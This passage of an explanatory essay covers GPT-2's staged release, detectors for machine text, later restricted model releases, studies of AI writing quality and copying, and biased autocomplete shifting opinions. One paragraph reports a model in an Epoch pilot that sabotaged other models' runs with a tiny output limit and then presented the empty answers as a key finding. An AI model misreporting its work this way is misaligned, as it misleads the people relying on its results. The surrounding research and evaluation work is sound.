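| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The readers' comments are more telling than the scores. Many readers had noticed inaccuracies and explained them away, or had noticed that the story named no sources and still trusted it because it sounded plausible. This is fairly strong evidence against Liberman's view, at least for news stories that people read quickly and have no reason to doubt. It doesn't show that the stories would have changed anyone's mind. Brookings compared a GPT-2 story with one from the Times and observed that a credible imitation shows what the tool can do but not necessarily what its political effects would be.

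OpenAI cited the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the full model, since it would add little to what was already public. By the same reasoning, withholding it after August had probably achieved little. The research was also not entirely independent of OpenAI, because Kreps and McCain coauthored the company's report. They later wrote *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* with Miles Brundage, who had helped write the original announcement.

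### Would software have noticed?

Solaiman and colleagues began with a simple detector that looks only at how often single words and pairs of words occur. On an even mix of human and machine text, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, it was right 88% of the time when the smallest GPT-2 wrote the machine text and 74% when the largest did.

The results depended heavily on how the program chose its words. When OpenAI limited GPT-2 to the 40 most likely words at each step, the simple detector's accuracy on the largest version rose from 74% to 93%. Text that never includes an unlikely word has a detectable statistical pattern, even if every sentence reads well. In a separate study that the report describes, human judges found this restricted text harder to recognise than more random text, presumably because it contains fewer absurdities. Text made to fool readers may therefore be easier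 for software to catch, and vice versa.

OpenAI's best detector, based on RoBERTa, recognised text from the full GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, which would not be enough for a website to act on. In an invented example of a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of each kind would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones. About five out of six flagged posts would therefore be written by humans. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. At 99.9%, the same calculation gives 9,990 correct flags and 990 false ones.

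Detectors were also less accurate on short texts and on text from fine-tuned generators. The accuracy of OpenAI's simple detector fell to 76% when the generator had been fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism found that fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 could produce text consistent with each of four extremist ideologies, and that GROVER's detector missed most of it. However, the detector almost never flagged human writing by mistake, so if it flags even one or two percent of the posts from a group of accounts, there is reason to suspect that a machine is writing for them, though the detector can't identify most of the individual posts. Websites can also use evidence other than the text, such as how quickly an account writes or how many accounts share an internet address.

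### What little misuse can show

For nine months OpenAI watched public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation, and found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but no significant attempt to do it. Most of these people had little technical understanding. The talk had died down by the middle of May, and Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had set it off. This gives some support to EFF's complaint, since the warning had apparently also reached people interested in misusing the model.

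OpenAI's monitoring could miss skilled groups, such as those working for governments, because they do not plan on public forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. It could say only that amateurs were a less immediate threat than it had thought.

It is tempting to conclude that the fears were baseless and the delay unnecessary. But if the delay worked, there would also have been little misuse, because the people most likely to cause trouble did not have the best model and others had time to prepare. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the delay was equally likely to have been unneeded or useful, and expects to see little misuse with a probability of 95% if it was unneeded and 85% if it was useful. After seeing little misuse, the odds have moved only from 50–50 to about 53–47. (Again, the numbers are invented, but any two similar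 probabilities give much the same result.)

Better evidence would come from the period after the delay ended in November 2019. A sudden rise in machine-made deception would have suggested that the delay had prevented some of it, and a year without one would have suggested that GPT-2 was never much use to deceivers, although better detectors and warier readers might also have helped.

### Half a billion web pages

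Google researchers came closest to looking for machine text on the open web in *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (Bahri, Metzler and colleagues, 2020), which cites Seabrook's essay. Their aim, though, was to test whether software for spotting machine text could also spot bad writing. They ran two detectors on a random sample of 500 million English web pages: OpenAI's RoBERTa detector and one that checks how predictable each word is to GPT-2.

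To see what the scores meant, they chose 105 long pages: 35 that a detector scored as least likely to be machine-written, 35 from the middle and 35 with the highest scores. Two people rated each page as incomprehensible, poorly written or reasonably well written. The OpenAI detector's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with these ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation for a filter trained specifically to recognise spam was 0.45. Choosing pages from the two extremes makes a high correlation easier to get than with ordinary pages, but the comparison with the spam filter is still striking.

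The share of low-quality pages jumped at the beginning of 2019. Bahri and colleagues suggest that text generators may have become good enough by then. OpenAI had feared such an increase, but the dates don't fit GPT-2 very well. OpenAI released the smallest version only in mid-February and the next one in May, so the full model can hardly be responsible for the jump.

The researchers also read the highest-scoring pages and found text that seemed to have been machine-translated into another language and back, strings of keywords aimed at search engines, hidden pornographic gibberish, and sites selling essays to students. Some of the essays may have been written by a program, though not necessarily one like GPT-2. Since the detector responds to bad writing of every kind, a high score does not identify who or what wrote the page. In a sample this size, wrongly flagging just 1% of human pages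 would add about five million false positives. The study is good evidence that the web contained a lot of rubbish, but it can't show how much of it came from GPT-2, before or after the full release.

The decision should be judged mostly on what OpenAI knew at the time. In February 2019 nobody had studied how people would react to text like GPT-2's, no good detector for it existed, and waiting a few months did fairly little harm, so the first delay seems defensible. The case for holding the model back was much weaker by the autumn, when comparable models were public. The publicity is harder to defend than the delay, because OpenAI could have asked for the same studies without first drawing so much attention to how its model could be misused.

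### From GPT-2 to Mythos

Staged release had a mixed record after GPT-2. OpenAI had chosen its own partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access instead, so that auditors would not fear losing it if they published something unflattering. Stability AI at first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted computers, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the model itself 12 days later.

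AI companies mostly stopped holding models back and instead released them after testing them and adding safeguards. Then in 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares the two decisions and finds much better evidence for the later one. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, compared with two from Anthropic's previous model. In 2019 OpenAI had only samples of prose and a list of possible harms. The developer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but he expected that the caution was justified this time.

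In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus saw the same trick again: "Scare, hype, release." He wrote this two months later, after Anthropic had added safeguards and put a Mythos-class model on general sale. He also pointed out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his colleague Jack Clark had both signed the GPT-2 announcement. Marcus is right about the pattern and who gains from it. But a company can profit from a true warning, and Anthropic had said it would add safeguards before a wider release. His argument would be stronger if he had shown that the security flaws were minor or that the safeguards did nothing.

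In 2019, OpenAI gave everyone a smaller model and kept the large one, whereas Anthropic now restricts some uses of a model that anyone can access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable, the version open to everyone, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic also keeps the model on computers it controls, so it can change the safeguards or cut off a customer. OpenAI could do neither once people had downloaded GPT-2, which is a good reason to be slower to publish a model than to sell access to one.

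On November 30, 2026, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay.

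Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Anyone who thought withholding GPT-2 was a publicity stunt will find that suspicious, but Amodei is open about wanting restraint to benefit the companies that practice it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that competitors start to copy careful companies when those companies attract better staff, and sometimes customers and good press. OpenAI had hoped in 2019 that others would follow its example, and some did for about six months, though all they could gain was a good reputation.

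## Whether a machine can write for the magazine, and what writers made of it

Mark Liberman objected mainly to the method of Seabrook's essay. *GPT-2 sure demos impressively [be skeptical]* quotes him on "evaluation by demonstration", which he says AI researchers learned to distrust 40 or 50 years ago. His reasons are that people over-generalise from what a machine does and treat it as if it were a person, and that anyone who wants to show how good a system is will keep the successes and discard the failures.

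The first problem is often called the ELIZA effect, after a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning its users' statements into questions. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, cite it as a reason to test machine text carefully. Dan Cohen noticed something similar in himself and other readers: "We complete a text, no matter how coherent it is". When Cohen gave GPT-2 the first two sentences of *Sense and Sensibility*, it wrote a passable if dull continuation that named two of the four Dashwood children John. Cohen supplied the joke himself, by imagining what Austen would have done with two Johns fighting over their name.

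Liberman recommended the Winograd Schema Challenge instead. In a typical question, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the program must work out what "it" refers to. Each question has a right answer, so nobody can make a program look better by picking out its best responses. But the questions test comprehension, not writing, and a program that answered them all correctly could still write a bad profile.

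A fair test of machine writing would fix in advance how to choose the machine's texts, compare them with human texts on the same subject, hide from readers which is which, and state what counts as success. Readers of Seabrook's essay could compare each machine continuation with what he had written himself, but they had just clicked "Read Predicted Text", so they knew which one came from the machine.

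### The first readers

Many readers who discussed the essay on MetaFilter were more uneasy than impressed. One feared that if people came to think of themselves as "flesh AI", the rich would find it easier to treat them as interchangeable. Another, who had studied AI, found "a kind of pointless & joyless exuberance" in machine writing and thought it rambled because it had no purpose. A third called the essay "a slog for the most part" and enjoyed only Seabrook's reflections on his own art. Another wrote, with some envy, that their version of predictive composing was to start an essay like this in their head, then see someone famous publish a better one in The New Yorker for $5,000.

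Cohen thought the most interesting GPT-2 texts were the weird ones, which came from models trained on narrower and more colourful material. Nostalgebraist's Nabokov model is one example. Another is the archaeologist Shawn Graham's model, which he trained on the works of the Egyptologist Flinders Petrie, who died in 1942, and then held a conversation with. A MetaFilter reader had trained a neural network on a few thousand titles from the site's advice forum, and it produced "What should I do with a bad idea?" and "Who wrote the story about a tomato?" The New Yorker's archive is a harder case, because it mixes the voices of many writers, and mistakes that are charming in an imitation of Petrie would not be charming in a magazine profile.

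In a 2021 New Yorker article, Stephen Marche looked back at Seabrook's experiment. He used Sudowrite, a writing tool built on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, to continue Coleridge's "Kubla Khan" in an "ominous" style. He found the eighteen lines it produced "beautiful, memorable" and said he would have believed someone who told him Coleridge wrote them. Marche concluded that literary style is an algorithm, and that for writers who use such tools, the art will lie in the intention and the craft of language will be "an afterthought".

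Liberman's objection applies here too, since an admirer who knew where the passage came from chose it. The passage includes a line about "all the stars that round her burn'd", which is almost word for word from a hymn Joseph Addison published in 1712. Marche does not mention this in the published excerpt. The similarity raises the question of how much of a model's good writing was first written by someone else.

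### How much GPT-2 copied

McCoy and colleagues had access to GPT-2's training text, so they could check the model's writing for copying. They gave it the openings of 1,000 web pages from outside that text and had it write about 1,000 words after each. They then checked whether each sequence of words it wrote had already appeared in the training text or earlier on the page. They used the pages' real continuations to measure how much repetition is normal in human writing.

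Across all the models in the study, including GPT-2, the human text had 1.4 to 3.3 times as many new two-word sequences as the machine text. But most of the models' sequences of five words or more were new, and their sequences longer than six words were new more often than those in the human text. GPT-2 also coined words, including "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness".

GPT-2 rarely copied more than ten tokens in a row from its training text, but in several cases it copied an entire passage of more than 1,000 words. McCoy and colleagues suspect that models copy at such length when a passage occurs many times in the training text.

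Changing the sampling settings can reduce copying but also lower quality. A higher temperature, for instance, made the text more original but less predictable to another model, and the study used that predictability as a rough measure of quality. With the best settings, GPT-2 came close to human web pages on both originality and quality, but web pages are a much lower standard than The New Yorker.

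Most of GPT-2's longer phrases were its own, but new phrases aren't necessarily good ones. Its waistcoat "in an overcoat with the body of a ship" is presumably original, but it makes no sense. When McCoy and colleagues read the new text, they found it mostly grammatical but fairly often self-contradictory. They did not test fine-tuned models, which might copy more because fine-tuning uses a much smaller body of text.

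### Blind readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, came much closer to a fair test. They preregistered the study and recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. For each piece, the writers imitated one of 50 admired authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie, in up to 450 words. They received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed outline of the passage's content. They were paid $75 per piece and had no time limit.

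The researchers gave the same instructions to three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). They also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using the author's complete works except the passage that the writers and the model were to imitate. They confirmed that the fine-tuned models had not reproduced their training text word for word.

Judges then saw a human version and a machine version without labels. Some chose the better-written one, while others also saw the original passage and chose the version closer to the author's style. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers recruited online. The table gives the approximate share of comparisons in which judges chose the machine version.

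| Judges and question | Models given instructions only | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Other readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| Other readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

The study's headline figures are odds ratios, which sound more dramatic. For trained writers judging style, the odds ratio for the fine-tuned model is 8.16. A machine that wins 74% of comparisons has odds of 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.85, and its human rival has odds of 0.26 / 0.74, or about 0.35. Dividing the first figure by the second gives roughly 8. (The first column of the table comes from the same calculation in reverse.)

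The trained writers' preference for the quality of the fine-tuned model's writing was fairly slight, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63%. Still, fine-tuning turned a clear defeat into a narrow win, seemingly in part because it removed clichés and other features typical of machine writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the texts from models given only instructions and 3% of those from the fine-tuned models.

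This suggests that Seabrook and his collaborator were right to fine-tune GPT-2 if they wanted it to sound like the magazine. It also fits Cohen's impression that narrow training texts work best, though Chakrabarty and colleagues did not compare models trained on one author with models trained on a mixed archive. Models trained on many books did no better than those trained on only a few.

The comparison was slightly uneven. The fine-tuned models had processed an author's complete works, while the writers had 20 samples. The writers were also imitating someone else, which most of them would not choose to do to show their ability. Each fine-tuned model supplied only one passage, so the second column is based on 30 machine texts. The college-educated readers hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.08 and 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement,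 so their percentages reflect a general leaning rather than a shared judgement.

Chakrabarty and colleagues cite two similar findings. In a New York Times quiz with more than 86,000 readers, 54% preferred the AI passages. The New Yorker has reported that accomplished novelists struggled to tell imitations by fine-tuned models from human writing.

The commercial threat is harder to judge. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, while the writers in the study would charge $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 buys only raw text, which somebody would still have to turn into a book. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a model trained to imitate one author can produce text that competes with the author's books, so such training should not count as fair use, the exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

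In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by 13 authors over AI training, Judge Chhabria thought famous authors would lose few readers to machines and unknown ones were at greater risk. Chakrabarty and colleagues think their results suggest otherwise. But the readers in their study did not know who had written what, and many people buy a Han Kang novel because Han Kang wrote it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say whether the preference would hold if the texts were labelled. Readers might also buy a book labelled as machine-written simply because it was cheaper.

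### From a passage to an article

An editor at The New Yorker needs more than 450 well-written words. Someone also has to find out facts, such as that Hemingway has fifty-two cats, and get them right. Chakrabarty and colleagues told their models what each passage should contain, so their study tested style and barely tested reporting or accuracy.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on whole work tasks. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write its own version of an article he had already published, on how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. He supplied the forecasts and results and pointed the model to earlier articles for style. The first draft had no graphs or links and left out some survey questions. Ho found the prose a little stiff, but the data work and the missing context were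 bigger problems.

In one passage, Claude suggested that forecasters had underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test because such tests get less public attention than tests of coding or mathematics. Ho could find no justification for this explanation, though it sounds reasonable. This kind of error is more dangerous than gravy in Hemingway's front yard, because any editor would notice the gravy, but only a fact-checker would ask how the writer knew about the forecasters.

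Ho then gave about forty comments over two rounds. Claude fixed some problems but introduced others, and he decided he would rather start from scratch. He gave AI a 5% chance of being able to write such an article to his liking, after two rounds of comments, by the end of 2026, and expected even odds only around late 2028 or early 2029. He reasoned that coding is more lucrative for AI companies, and that because good writing is hard to measure, they will struggle to "hill-climb their way to becoming Ernest Hemingway".

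Epoch AI followed this with a larger test in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks, including short research reports, with roughly the information a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task and no human help. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected every one of these pieces or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

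The failures often came from poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A journalist who made the equivalent mistake would have a striking story that no facts supported.

Epoch AI tested six models for a November report, including newer versions of both models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) writes that none of the six met the standard for Epoch's employees. But Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making, which Hong and colleagues dropped from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Graphs had been a weak point of the article that Claude wrote for Ho, so at least this part of the work has improved quickly.

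These tests have weaknesses too. Ho knew which draft was the machine's and was comparing it with his own article, so Liberman's complaint would also apply fairly to him. Epoch AI took its tasks from its own work, and none of the five areas required interviews, which a New Yorker profile usually depends on. A model can now beat trained writers at a page-long imitation, but nobody has shown in a comparable test that one can report a profile.

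### Whose words are they?

Seabrook let a machine write only three words for him, "proud of you", but he described this as crossing his Rubicon. One MetaFilter reader thought automatic composition makes it "harder to hear what our hearts need to express." That is a little unfair in this case, because Seabrook was proud of his son and glad to have a reason to say so. Suggestions would be more worrying if they led people to write things they didn't already believe, and then to believe them.

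Maurice Jakesch, then a doctoral student in information science, tested this by asking more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant he had biased for or against social media. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these participants were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. Some may have accepted its suggestions to finish sooner, but participants who used the assistant were also significantly more likely to say they held its opinion.

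*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, and most of them did not notice its bias. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the researchers also warned people about the bias and were surprised that this did not reduce the shift.

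Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that suggestions had a stronger effect than arguments people simply read. The researchers' explanation is that people who accept a suggestion are in effect writing the biased view themselves, which can change what they think. This gives Seabrook's unease some support, but the researchers built the bias into the assistant on purpose, and a survey straight after the task can't show whether a change of opinion lasts.

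Suggestions that nobody has deliberately biased can also change people's writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Indian and American participants wrote either with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. The Indian participants who received suggestions wrote more like Americans and described even their own food and festivals as a Western visitor might. This is closer to what Smart Compose does every day, because offering the most likely phrase pulls users towards what is already common.

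A common phrase may be exactly right in a father's e-mail, but it is a bigger problem in a magazine that pays writers to sound like themselves. The novelist Vauhini Vara, quoted by Chakrabarty and colleagues, describes ChatGPT's voice as "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat" and points out that great characters, plots, style and endings are none of these.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how readers see a writer, and the writer's opinions, when AI has helped with the text. Seabrook's son could not have told from the e-mail that his father had been about to write "pleased".
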